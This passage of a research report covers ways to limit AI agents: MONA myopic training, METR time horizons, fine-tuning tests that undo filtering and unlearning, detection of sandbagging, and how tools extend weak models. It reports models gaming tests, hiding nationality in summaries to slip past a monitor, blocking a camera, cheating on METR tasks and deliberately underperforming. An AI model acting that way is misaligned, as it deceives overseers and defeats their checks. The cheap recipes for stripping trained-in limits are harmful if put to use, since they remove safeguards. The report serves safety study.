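In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for its immediate reward and for the rewards that come later. Developers often discount later rewards, which shortens the agent's planning horizon somewhat. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, a reward 50 steps away counts for about 0.5% of its value. A large enough reward can still outweigh the discount, so a hard cut-off after a certain number of steps limits the horizon more firmly.

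The most drastic cut-off counts only the immediate reward. This makes many agents useless, because good first steps often bring no reward by themselves. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a remedy, whose name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". After each step, an overseer judges how useful the step seems for the rest of the job, without seeing how it turns out. The overseer can be a person or another model. For step *i*, the two kinds of training maximise

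ordinary: *r*ᵢ + *γr*ᵢ₊₁ + *γ*²*r*ᵢ₊₂ + …

MONA: *r*ᵢ + *A*ᵢ

where *r* is the reward from the environment, *γ* is the discount factor and *A* is the overseer's approval. The agent can still learn long strategies, but only through steps that make sense to the overseer. Training gives it no reason to learn a strategy that pays off in a way the overseer can't foresee.

#### Three experiments

Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether limiting how far ahead an agent plans prevents reward hacking that takes several steps. In each experiment, they compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning, using the same rewards for both.

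In the first, a version of Gemini wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. It earned one reward for correct tests and another for passing them. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but trivial, such as ones that all had the same answer, and then wrote poor programs that passed. The model trained with MONA earned less reward but did better on a separate set of good tests. (The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer at the start, so that it would have something to learn.)

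In the second experiment, the model rewrote each loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then used only the rewritten text to accept or reject it. In the artificial data, nationality always matched the correct decision, while cash flow matched it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the rewritten text.

With ordinary training, the model learned to hide the applicant's nationality in the tone of its summary. For a teacher who earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113, the summary was favorable when the application said she was Welsh, citing her low ratio of debt to income. When the researchers changed only her nationality, to English, the summary was unfavorable, citing her very low disposable income. The model scored higher than it could have without using nationality, and the monitor detected almost none of this. The model trained with MONA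 reached about the best score possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality made no difference to its results.

In the third experiment, an agent had to push one of two boxes into a hole on a grid. The game ended when a camera detected a box going in, so an agent could earn more by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both into the hole. With accurate approval, the one-step agent did the job as intended, and agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera. When the researchers made the approval unreliable, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to do the job at all, but they could still find a horizon long enough for the job and too short for the agent to learn to block the camera. This is a small practical example of the middle level of capability that Marklund and colleagues proved must exist.

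#### Costs and remaining problems

MONA makes an agent less capable almost by definition, because it rules out good strategies that people don't understand along with bad ones. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol, which baffled top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved of it. In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, because the possible harm was still limited and developers could usually detect and correct reward hacking.

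That advice has become less convincing. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one case, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the tests it would later have to pass. MONA is meant to discourage this kind of trick, since the early step is useful only because of the later one.

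The method depends on the overseer predicting results instead of observing them. In another test with the loan applications, the researchers based approval on decisions that a frozen model made from the rewritten text. The agent learned to signal nationality to the frozen model, and the reward hacking returned. Trying to improve approval by checking actual results can therefore undo the protection.

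MONA also does not prevent tricks that take only one step, such as writing a program that detects the tests and prints the expected answers. Steps have to be small enough that no single one could do unacceptable damage, and keeping them that small becomes harder as agents get more capable. The agent still has an incentive to make its current step look better to the overseer than it is, so MONA is less reliable for an agent that is good at persuasion.

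Whether MONA limits capability is debatable. It changes what training rewards, much like Bostrom's example of an AI that values only its next few tokens, but it doesn't remove any planning ability that a general model already has. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a model might pursue a long scheme for reasons that this training didn't create. Because the overseer looks ahead on the agent's behalf, the finished agent may also achieve long-term goals, and the first theorem could then apply to it. MONA would come closest to a real limit in a network trained from scratch, which would have no planning ability from earlier training.

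### How long a task current agents can complete

The best-known measure of how long a task AI agents can complete is METR's time horizon. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR times human experts on tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, then fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from how long a task takes a person. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the agent is predicted to succeed half the time. It doesn't measure how long the agent itself works, which is usually much less.

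The table gives METR's estimates for four models, as collected in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | Range | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 2.7–10.4 hours | 49 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours | 5.3–60.6 hours | 70 minutes |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 hours | 3.1–12.8 hours | 54 minutes |
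| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | April 2026 | 17.4 hours | 8.5–55.1 hours | 3.1 hours |

The ranges are wide because the collection contained few long tasks. In January, METR (2026) expanded it to 228 tasks, of which 31 take people at least eight hours. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated how long the rest take. METR considers any result above 16 hours unreliable.

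Cheating adds to the uncertainty. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours if it counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it left those attempts out, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of the three reliable.

An agent that is harmless only because it can't yet manage long tasks will soon stop being harmless. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task the best models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months, a tenfold increase each year. METR published an update with longer and more open-ended tasks on 20 November 2026, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

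Agents do worse at work that needs judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Figures from real jobs are also lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of the company's own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* concludes from such data that METR's chart greatly overstates the length of the real research tasks AI can handle.

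Both kinds of measurement matter for safety. A plan to take control of an organisation would be messy, with no automatic score and many people to deal with, so the lower figures are probably the better guide there. Breaking into a computer is much more like METR's tasks, because the attacker can tell at once whether an attempt has worked.

### How to measure a horizon limit

A builder can't confirm that an agent's planning horizon is shorter using METR's measure alone, because hours of human work aren't the same as the number of steps that depend on each other. METR does exclude jobs that people could easily split up, so 1,000 separate one-hour problems don't count as a 1,000-hour task. But a program that takes a person a day of trial and error may take an agent one attempt. An agent trained with MONA might also do well on long tasks by taking one sensible step after another.

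A better test would use tasks from the agent's own domain in which the builder can vary the number of dependent steps without making any step harder. In some tasks, the right first step should look like a mistake. For example, a delivery robot might have to move away from a locked door to fetch the key. An agent that really looks only one step ahead will keep heading for the door.

The builder can then compare the results with what errors alone would produce. Aguirre calculates that an agent that gets 97% of single steps right should still complete about 30% of 40-step tasks. An agent whose success falls gradually as tasks get longer is merely unreliable, but one that completes most five-step tasks and almost no ten-step tasks has a short horizon. The builder should run the test with the agent's scaffold attached, since ordinary software can chain short steps into a long plan.

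Safety also depends on a different success rate than usefulness does. A customer may want an agent that succeeds at least 80% of the time, but a scheme that works one time in five could still be a disaster. METR's curve is symmetric when task length is on a logarithmic scale, so the 20% horizon is longer than the 50% horizon by the same factor that the 50% horizon is longer than the 80% horizon. For Claude Opus 4.5 that factor is six, so the model would have an 80% chance of completing a task of about 49 minutes and a 20% chance of completing one of about 29 hours.

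## Testing whether a limit survives fine-tuning

Anyone who has an agent's weights can train it further, which may remove the limits its builder set. Some people will do this to restore the missing ability, and others will restore it by accident, for example when a company adapts the agent to its own documents. A tamper test measures how much training it takes to undo a limit. Almost all published tests cover limits on knowledge, but research on small models gives some idea of how well limits on level of ability survive further training.

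### How a tamper test works

The tester needs the limited model and an unlimited one of the same size and design, trained in the same way but without the limit. The test has five steps:

1. Measure both models on the missing subject. The difference is what the limit has removed.
2. Fine-tune the limited model on the subject, and measure it again at regular intervals.
3. Stop when it matches the unlimited model, or when the budget runs out.
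4. Check that it has kept its other abilities.
5. Convert the number of tokens it needed into computing and money.

Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token. Fine-tuning a model with 3 billion weights on a billion tokens therefore takes 6 × 3 billion × 1 billion operations, or 18 exaFLOPs (an exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ operations). Maiwald and colleagues assume that an H100, a widely used AI chip, runs at 34% of its peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second and rents for $4 an hour. On these assumptions, an exaFLOP takes about 50 minutes and costs $3.30, so this fine-tuning costs about $60.

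The check on other abilities matters because fine-tuning can damage a model. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 21 open models kept refusing harmful requests after tampering. It counted an attempt only if the model's score on a general test fell by no more than 10%. Without that rule, some models agreed to harmful requests but had lost so much ability that they might not have been useful in practice.

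### Choices that decide the result

A limit can look stronger than it is if testers try only one fine-tuning setting. For example, the learning rate controls how much each training step changes the weights. The limit can look strong because the rate is too low and the model learns slowly, or because the rate is too high and fine-tuning wrecks the model. Glarou and Jaggi therefore tried a range of learning rates on each model and reported the fastest recovery. Hossain and colleagues tried 40 combinations of settings for each type of attack on each model, and found at least one effective attack on every model, including five with added defences.

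The choice of measure matters just as much. Glarou and Jaggi fine-tuned medically ignorant models on papers from PubMed, a database of medical research, until they predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. Their filtered model with 521 million weights reached that point after 120,000 tokens but was no better at answering medical exam questions than before. Its loss on the correct answers was 1.37 above the unfiltered model's at the start and 1.54 above it at the end. Testers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether the limit had survived, depending on whether they measured loss on medical text or on exam answers.

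The result also depends on what data the tester has. A test with a large, well-chosen dataset shows what a well-prepared attacker could do, but is little guide to what someone could do if they had to find the data first. Results are also hard to compare because researchers measure the amount of fine-tuning differently, using tokens, training steps, compute or effort, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*.

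### Why unlearned knowledge comes back so quickly

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports that a few dozen steps of fine-tuning have consistently undone the leading unlearning methods. Developers often report that their new defences withstand fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but when other researchers attack the same kinds of defence, the best withstand only several hundred steps. Methods that last longer tend to make the model less fluent and less knowledgeable in general.

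One explanation is that unlearning leaves most of the knowledge in the model. O'Brien and colleagues quote earlier research by Jain and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over a model's abilities and seldom changes the abilities themselves. Further training can remove the wrapper.

O'Brien and colleagues saw this happen with circuit breaking, an unlearning method that scrambles a model's internal activity when a forbidden subject comes up. They fine-tuned the protected models on ordinary Wikipedia text, which wasn't chosen to teach the forbidden biology, and the protection quickly stopped working. The same fine-tuning didn't teach the forbidden biology to models whose original training data had been filtered to exclude it.

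A model's ignorance before fine-tuning therefore does not reliably predict how much fine-tuning is needed to undo it. In Glarou and Jaggi's largest models, filtering raised the loss on medical papers by only 0.21, while applying the unlearning method RMU to the filtered model raised it by 4.05. Yet undoing both took only 150,000 tokens of fine-tuning, compared with 100,000 for filtering alone.

They found the same mismatch in two versions of a model with 113 million weights, both trained with their own method, which suppresses a subject during training. The versions differed only in whether suppression and ordinary training shared the running averages that the training program uses to calculate its steps. Medical loss rose by 13.83 with shared averages and by only 0.75 with separate ones. Yet the version with the much higher loss took slightly less fine-tuning to restore.

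### Tests of filtered models

#### A language model without dangerous biology

The best-known evidence that filtering lasts comes from O'Brien and colleagues' models with 6.9 billion weights. The researchers fine-tuned them on 24,453 scientific documents, going through the collection twice. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as models protected by circuit breaking. (Maiwald and colleagues describe these figures as the amount of training it takes to recover the lost performance.)

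The 305 million tokens are only 0.055% of the 550 billion on which the models originally trained. Training on them takes about 12.6 exaFLOPs by the formula above. Maiwald and colleagues put the cost of one such run at about $50 for someone who already has the data and the skill. O'Brien and colleagues say that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms, since anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands more at little extra cost. They used one learning rate throughout and acknowledge that a different attack would probably work better.

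Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) later retested the same models in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. Different sets of weights can produce exactly the same answers but learn at different speeds, so they converted the filtered model to an equivalent set that learned faster. The conversion took little compute. After 293 updates, the converted model reached 69.3% on the questions it was training on, about the same as the unfiltered model's 68.9%. Without the conversion, the filtered model reached 58.5%. They could also convert the unfiltered model so that it learned more slowly than the filtered one.

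Rosati and colleagues' results don't quite establish their conclusion that filtering may have little or no effect on tamper resistance. On questions held back from training, the converted filtered model scored 54.0% and the unfiltered one 60.0%, and with only three runs of each it is hard to tell whether the gap is real. They also trained on test questions rather than on hundreds of millions of tokens of scientific text. But the result shows that the measured resistance depended partly on how the developers happened to write down the weights, which an attacker can change.

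They also prove that missing information alone doesn't guarantee slow recovery. Suppose a model answers *a·x*, where *x* is either 1 or −1 and the correct answer is always *x*. If *a* is 0, the model answers 0 every time, so its answers contain no information about the correct ones. The loss is ½(*a* − 1)², and its derivative at *a* = 0 is −1. One training step of size 1 therefore changes *a* from 0 to 1, which makes every answer correct. Recovery is this fast because the model already multiplies *x* by *a*, so training only has to change *a*.

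#### Protein models without viruses

Maiwald and colleagues ran the test on protein models of five sizes, fine-tuning each on the viral proteins that filtering had removed. The table shows the fine-tuning needed for models trained without viral proteins or their close relatives to predict one group of viral proteins as well as unfiltered models did. The costs are based on the researchers' assumptions about chips and prices.

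| Weights | Computing | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million and 35 million | Under 0.04 exaFLOPs | Under 15 cents |
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 exaFLOPs | $1–1.50 |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 exaFLOPs | $14–15 |
| 3 billion | 14–24 exaFLOPs | $47–79 |

The results are ranges because the researchers measured the models only at intervals, and they measured the largest model four times. That model's original training took about 6 × 3 billion × 315 billion operations, or 5,670 exaFLOPs, so undoing the filter took roughly 0.25 to 0.4% of the original training compute.

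The compute needed for recovery again depended on the measure. In the largest model, restoring the ability to predict the effects of mutations took only 4.8 to 7.1 exaFLOPs, about a third as much as restoring the ability to predict sequences. This recovery is an average over many laboratory datasets, and the model remained somewhat behind on a few of them. Recovery also made the 650-million-weight model slightly worse at non-viral proteins, but it lost less than a tenth as much there as it gained on viral ones.

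These figures leave out the cost of finding the data, which is reasonable for proteins because most of the relevant sequences are public. Maiwald and colleagues tested only one kind of fine-tuning and think cheaper attacks may exist.

#### Suppression during training

The suppression steps that Glarou and Jaggi add to document filtering increase training compute by about 2%. The table shows how many tokens of medical papers it took to undo each limit.

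| Weights | Document filtering | Filtering, then RMU | Token filtering | Filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million | 0.17 million | 0.16 million | 0.39 million |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.17 million | 0.18 million | 0.47 million |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.16 million | 0.18 million | 1.58 million |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 million | 0.15 million | 0.23 million | 2.09 million |

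At the largest model size, suppression made the limit about 20 times as hard to undo as filtering alone, and the advantage grew with each increase in size. But undoing it still took only 2.09 million tokens of fine-tuning, about 0.01% of what the model saw in training. At the speed Maiwald and colleagues assume, that much fine-tuning would take one chip about 40 seconds and cost 4 cents. Undoing filtering alone would take two seconds.

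Loss on medical papers probably understates the benefit. When Glarou and Jaggi continued fine-tuning their two largest models well past this point, the suppressed models were still worse at medical questions than the filtered ones, though they had caught up with the token-filtered models by then. The researchers trained each model only once, so some of the differences between sizes may be due to chance.

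#### Comparing the three studies

The filtered language model in O'Brien and colleagues' study withstood fine-tuning on up to 3,000 times as many tokens as the one in Glarou and Jaggi's. At least part of that gap must come from how the studies were set up. Glarou and Jaggi measured loss on medical papers, which their filter had barely raised, so the model had little to recover. They also searched for the learning rate that recovered it fastest. O'Brien and colleagues tested their model with exam questions and used a fixed rate. The studies also used different models, subjects and filters. A claim that a limit survives a certain number of tokens means very little without these details.

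The studies also disagree about how model size affects the amount of training needed to undo filtering. Undoing the filter took a larger share of the original training tokens as the protein models grew, whereas Rathi and Radford found that this share fell as language models grew. Glarou and Jaggi's figures for document filtering agree with Rathi and Radford's, since the number of tokens needed fell slightly while the model and its training text each grew ninefold.

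### When a higher cost makes a difference

Making a limit 20 times as expensive to undo won't stop anyone if undoing it then costs 4 cents. The same factor would matter more for a limit that already cost $50,000 to undo, because it would raise the cost to $1 million, but nobody has shown that it would apply to such a limit. Maiwald and colleagues think the cost of undoing a limit could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. If that cost stayed at 0.4% of the cost of the original training, undoing a limit on a model that cost $100 million to train would cost about $400,000. That would deter most individuals but not a large company or a government, and the results from language models suggest that the percentage may shrink.

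Data may be a bigger obstacle than computing power. O'Brien and colleagues took their documents from a project that reportedly spent more than $200,000 on its datasets and test questions, and that material was a fairly harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They expect dangerous material to be considerably harder to collect, because recognising it takes expertise. But they also say nobody understands how the effort put into a dataset affects what a model learns from it.

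A relative gain can matter a great deal when data is the bottleneck. The documents in their collection average about 6,200 tokens. At that length, undoing Glarou and Jaggi's filter took about 16 documents, and undoing suppression took about 340. For medicine the difference is trivial, because anyone can download thousands of papers. For a company's trade secrets or an obscure laboratory technique, there may not be 340 documents in the world. (An attacker could go over a small collection repeatedly, so the number of documents isn't a strict minimum.)

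The same difference matters when someone removes a limit by accident. A hospital that fine-tunes a scheduling agent on its own records could easily include 16 documents' worth of medical text without thinking about it.

The skill an attacker needs, by contrast, doesn't increase with the number of tokens. Even the weakest limit stops someone who can't fine-tune a model, and having to run the program for longer barely slows someone who can. Making a limit more tamper-resistant therefore does little to raise the skill required, unless it forces the attacker to use a different method.

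### Raising the level of a small model

A builder may choose a small model partly because it reasons badly. Fine-tuning can also overcome this limit, and the attacker doesn't need to collect documents, because a stronger model can write the training material. *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers* (2022) showed that small models improved a lot when they trained on a large model's reasoning as well as its answers. Some outperformed the large model, which had 175 billion weights. Training on several different solutions to each problem helped more than training on one.

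*Fine Until Fine-Tuned* (Sheikh, 2026) describes two later recipes, s1 and LIMO, which train a model on a thousand worked solutions or fewer. s1 goes through its set five times and LIMO 15 times. A thousand examples is far too few to teach mathematics from the beginning, so most of the ability must already be in the model.

Sheikh's own experiments support this. He started with a model with 9 billion weights that solved 94.7% of a set of competition problems when made to reason before answering. He trained one copy on 579 of its own correct solutions, about eight times each, and another on 4,480 different solutions, once each. Both still solved about 95%. He then trained both copies on everyday instructions for 20 updates at a high learning rate. The copy trained on more solutions was unaffected, but the copy trained on repeated solutions fell to 59.3%. After a harsher stage that rewarded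 bare answers, it fell to 22.5%.

Someone who tested only the weakened copy might conclude that it was bad at mathematics. But a single update on new worked solutions raised its score from 59.3% to 84.7%, and five updates, with 160 examples in all, closed 98% of the gap to the other copy. Twenty updates on responses that showed the format of reasoning, with almost no mathematics in them, did just as well. (Sheikh trained only small adapters, so the original weights were intact throughout.)

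Small sets of solutions seem to be much better at bringing out an ability a model already has than at creating a new one. When Sheikh tried a skill that the starting model could not perform within a fixed answer length, the model trained repeatedly on a few examples mostly learned less. Bigger improvements can take far more data. Training on 1.2 million worked solutions roughly doubled the score of Nvidia's small Nano model on olympiad programming problems. Nano's size may still have limited how well it could do, but that limit was much higher than its original score suggested.

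A builder who relies on a small model being weak should fine-tune a copy on a stronger model's solutions and treat the copy's performance as the small model's level of capability. The solutions should cover abilities that would be dangerous, such as planning or hacking, as well as the agent's job.

### Telling hidden ability from missing ability

A model may score low because it lacks an ability or because it has the ability and isn't using it. To find out which methods can tell the difference, researchers need models whose hidden abilities they already know about. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) trains models to perform well only when their instructions contain a password, and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. It then tests whether the hidden ability can be brought out without the password. A method that fails this test can't be trusted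 to find abilities that nobody knows about.

O'Brien and colleagues cite several studies, apparently including this one, in which fine-tuning on a few examples was particularly effective at revealing hidden abilities. But success on a password-locked model is limited evidence, because the method tests only for abilities that the right prompt could bring out, and the result depends on how well the researchers locked the model. Reinforcement learning may work less well on real models, because it can reward an ability only if the model occasionally shows it. The experiments also don't cover cases where a developer hides an ability from auditors and designs the model to resist fine-tuning.

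Another method needs no examples of the hidden ability. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024) reports that adding random noise consistently raised the scores of models that had been told to underperform. Random changes can't teach a model biology or mathematics, so an improvement suggests that the model already had the knowledge. If the score doesn't rise, the test is inconclusive.

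Training on unrelated material works on the same principle. The forbidden biology came back after training on Wikipedia, and the mathematical reasoning came back after training on the format of reasoning, so the models must have kept most of each ability. This is better evidence that an ability was kept than fast recovery during training on the subject itself, because a capable model can also learn a new subject quickly.

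An experiment by Rosati and colleagues with a tiny language model shows how misleading speed can be. They measured how many steps of fine-tuning three versions needed to learn a simple task on which guessing scores about 50%:

- The version that had learned the task and then had it removed took 252 steps on average.
- The version with general language training that had never learned the task took only 75.
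- The version that started from random weights had not learned it after 1,000.

Of the two versions with general training, the one that had never seen the task learned it more than three times as fast as the other, so speed was not a sign of hidden knowledge. The biggest difference in speed was between having general training and having none. This is why a knowledge limit on a general model is easy to undo, and why a narrow network trained from scratch should be harder to retrain for other tasks.

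None of the three studies of filtered models tested whether fine-tuning could restore general reasoning or planning, because their filters hadn't removed either. A builder who has pruned a general model down to one job could test this by fine-tuning both that model and a randomly initialised network of the same size on unrelated jobs. If the pruned model learns these jobs much faster than the random network, it has probably kept a lot of general ability, even if it scored zero on the jobs before fine-tuning.

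### Public weights and access through a provider

How much tamper resistance an agent needs depends on who can change its weights. When a developer publishes them, anyone can fine-tune the model in private, for as long as they like, and switch off any filters that came with it. The developer can't recall the copies. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* notes that in April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that was excessively flattering and encouraged self-harm, but could not do the same with its open model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

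*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) holds that any safeguard trained into an open model has to survive deliberate fine-tuning. It cites the International AI Safety Report's assessment that training models to resist tampering is promising but has so far been hard to do robustly. Few developers publish tests of this resistance. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, gpt-oss was the only leading open model whose developer had reported fine-tuning it adversarially before release.

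A provider that keeps the weights can check who its customers are, monitor what they do and withdraw the model. Many providers let customers fine-tune through their service, but they can inspect the training data and test the finished model before the customer can use it. Inspecting the data isn't enough, since Hossain and colleagues describe attacks that disguise harmful examples or mix a few of them into harmless ones. Testing the finished model on the subject it is meant to lack is safer, because it doesn't depend on recognising harmful data.

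Tamper tests are useful even to a provider that allows no fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues note that when a model resists many kinds of tampering, this is strong evidence that it lacks the ability rather than declining to use it. A provider whose model passes these tests has less to fear from users who find a clever prompt, or from a thief who copies the weights.

A developer can also choose something between the two, such as publishing part of a model and running the rest on its own servers, though attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing part. Other options are to tie the model to particular secure hardware, or to encrypt it so that it runs only with the developer's permission. Current methods for computing on encrypted data can handle only models with tens of millions of weights, which is too few for most language models but might be enough for a narrow agent.

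## What tools and retrieval add to a limited agent

An agent can gain abilities without changes to its weights. For example, a language model that can't multiply large numbers can get the right product by using a calculator. A limit on the model therefore limits the system only if no tool, memory or surrounding program supplies what the model lacks.

The table assumes a model that can read and follow instructions, and shows which limits become weaker with the usual additions. A chess engine couldn't use most of these additions.

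| Addition | Breadth | Level | Planning horizon | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved documents | A little | A little | Hardly | Strongly |
| Code execution | Hardly | Strongly, for anything a program can calculate | Somewhat, because a program can search through plans | Hardly, unless the code can reach the internet |
| More computing per answer | Hardly | Strongly, for problems that divide into steps | Somewhat, through fewer errors | Hardly |
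| External memory | Hardly | A little | Strongly, with repeated calls | Gradually, as notes build up |
| Repeated calls by a scaffold | Hardly | Somewhat | Strongly | Hardly |
| Calls to a general model | Completely | Up to the general model's level | Up to the general model's horizon | Up to the general model's knowledge |

### Retrieved documents

O'Brien and colleagues tested retrieval on the models they had trained without dangerous biology. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each of 1,000 biology paper abstracts. The questions had to be hard for a non-expert to answer without the abstract but trivial with it. They tested each model twice, once with only the questions and once with the relevant abstract in its prompt.

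The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstracts, but did nearly as well as the unfiltered model when given them. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the small remaining gap may reflect knowledge that the unfiltered model could combine with the abstract.

This result isn't surprising, because filtering had left the models' general abilities almost intact. EleutherAI's *deep ignorance unfiltered*, a page published with the models, gives scores on two existing tests. One of the filtered models scored 34.0% on dangerous biology, compared with 43.0% for the unfiltered model, but their scores on general knowledge were nearly the same, at 44.8% and 44.9%.

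The experiment gave each model the right paragraph, with nothing misleading in it. It didn't test whether a model could find that paragraph, or combine dozens of papers into a working procedure. O'Brien and colleagues also point out that where harmful information is easy to find, a person could search for it directly, so the model might add little. That is reasonable for misuse, but it doesn't apply to loss of control, where the concern is what the agent itself can learn. Even if a developer filtered out material about honeypots, as Rathi and Radford suggested, an agent with a web browser could look them up.

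Circuit breaking, the unlearning method that fine-tuning easily undoes, did help here. Filtered models with circuit breaking resisted answering correctly even when the abstracts they were given contained the answer. But no model withstood fine-tuning combined with access to the abstracts.

#### Small models with search

Small models often fail to use search, even though it should help them most because they know less than large ones. In *Search, Do not Guess*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that small models searched less often than large ones and made up answers instead. The researchers fine-tuned a model with 1.7 billion weights on examples in which the agent always looked facts up. The table compares it with models from the same family that lacked this training, all with the same search tool. Scores measure how closely the words of an answer match the correct one. HotpotQA questions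 require a few linked facts, while BrowseComp-Plus requires much longer searches.

| Model | HotpotQA | BrowseComp-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion weights | 42.3 | 3.2 |
| 1.7 billion, trained to search | 57.6 | 10.0 |
| 8 billion | 58.2 | 16.0 |
| 32 billion | 60.3 | 21.0 |

The training closed 85% of the gap to the largest model on HotpotQA but only 38% on BrowseComp-Plus. Search makes up for missing facts much better than for poor planning. Similarly, a search agent with fewer than 15 billion weights in *InfoAgent* (2025) scored 90.4 on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, but 15.3 on BrowseComp. *Lucy* (2025) describes a model with 1.7 billion weights, small enough for a phone, that scored 78.3% on SimpleQA with web search, about the same as a far larger DeepSeek model.

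Liu and colleagues also measured how much their small model depended on search by having it answer some of its search queries from memory. When it did this for the 10% of queries it was most confident about, its HotpotQA score fell by 15 points, while the score of the model with 32 billion weights fell by 0.6. The small model still had very little knowledge of its own, but this hardly affected its score when it could use a search tool.

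### Running code

Code execution mainly raises an agent's level. To find which numbers below a million have some unusual property, a model can write a five-line program. Checking them all in text would take millions of tokens, with a chance of error at each token. Lin and Xu (2025) proved in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* that access to a code interpreter strictly enlarges the set of problems a language model can solve, because some strategies are impossible in text or far too long to write out.

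Experiments also suggest that tools can extend what a model is able to solve. *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning* (2025) gave models many attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded, which helps to separate abilities a model rarely shows from ones it lacks. Models that could run code did significantly better on all four tests. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) reaches the same conclusion about code from experiments with a mathematics model of 7 billion weights. In *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026), models allowed up to 128 tool calls per problem solved more competition problems than they did in text alone, and with shorter answers.

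It is less clear how much a small model gains. The table shows results collected in *AgentMath* (2025) on two years of AIME, an American mathematics contest. The three small models below the first row are versions of the model in that row, each with different further training.

| Model | Runs code | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | No | 28.8% | 21.8% |
| CoRT-1.5B | Yes | 43.1% | 30.2% |
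| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | No | 40.0% | 30.0% |
| Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-Qwen-1.5B | No | 49.6% | 36.0% |
| OpenAI o3 | No | 91.6% | 88.9% |
| OpenAI o3 | Yes | 95.2% | 98.4% |

The small model that could run code did no better than the best small model that couldn't. Code carries out a method perfectly, but the model still has to come up with the method. Code execution therefore weakens a level limit least in jobs where the hard part is choosing an approach.

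Writing code can also let an agent carry out longer plans than it could work out by itself. An agent that can't plan a delivery route step by step may still be able to write a standard route-finding program and follow the route it finds.

### Gains without retraining

A model can also improve just by using more computation for each answer. In *Select-Then-Decompose* (2025), a model solved 33% of a set of school word problems when it answered directly and 93% when it reasoned step by step, using nearly four times as many tokens. A builder who had tested only direct answers would have underestimated the model's ability to do arithmetic.

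Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, tried to put gains like this on a single scale by asking how much more computing a developer would have to use in training to get the same improvement without the addition. If a model trained with computing *C* does as well with a tool as a model trained with *C*′ does without it, the tool's compute-equivalent gain is *C*′/*C*.

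Toolformer is a model with 6.7 billion weights, fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and several other tools. It beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, on tests of facts, mathematics and dates. GPT-3 took about 20 times as much computing to train, so learning to use tools improved Toolformer's results on those tests more than a 20-fold increase in training compute would have. The table gives some other estimates of such gains.

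| Addition | Gain | One-time cost, as a share of training | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer's tools | More than 20 | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| A web browser | More than 13 | 0.01% | Unchanged |
| Retrieving similar text | More than 43 on one test | Under 3.3% | Up to 1.1 times |
| Reasoning step by step | More than 9 | None | 10 times |
| An agent scaffold | More than 10 | None | About 80 times |
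| Picking the best of 100 answers | More than 26 | 0.05% | 200 times |

These figures are now mainly of historical interest because they describe models from 2023 and earlier. Davidson and colleagues took them from other researchers' papers without running their own experiments. Each gain also applies only to particular tests. For example, a calculator that improves arithmetic as much as 20 times the training compute would does not help with translation.

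The cost of these additions matters more to a builder than the exact gains. Most cost less than 1% as much as the original training, so people who could never train such a model can still improve one. Davidson and colleagues therefore proposed a safety buffer: putting protections in place before a model reaches the level considered dangerous, to leave room for later improvements. For a limited agent, this means setting the limit well below the level the builder considers safe.

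### Memory and repeated calls

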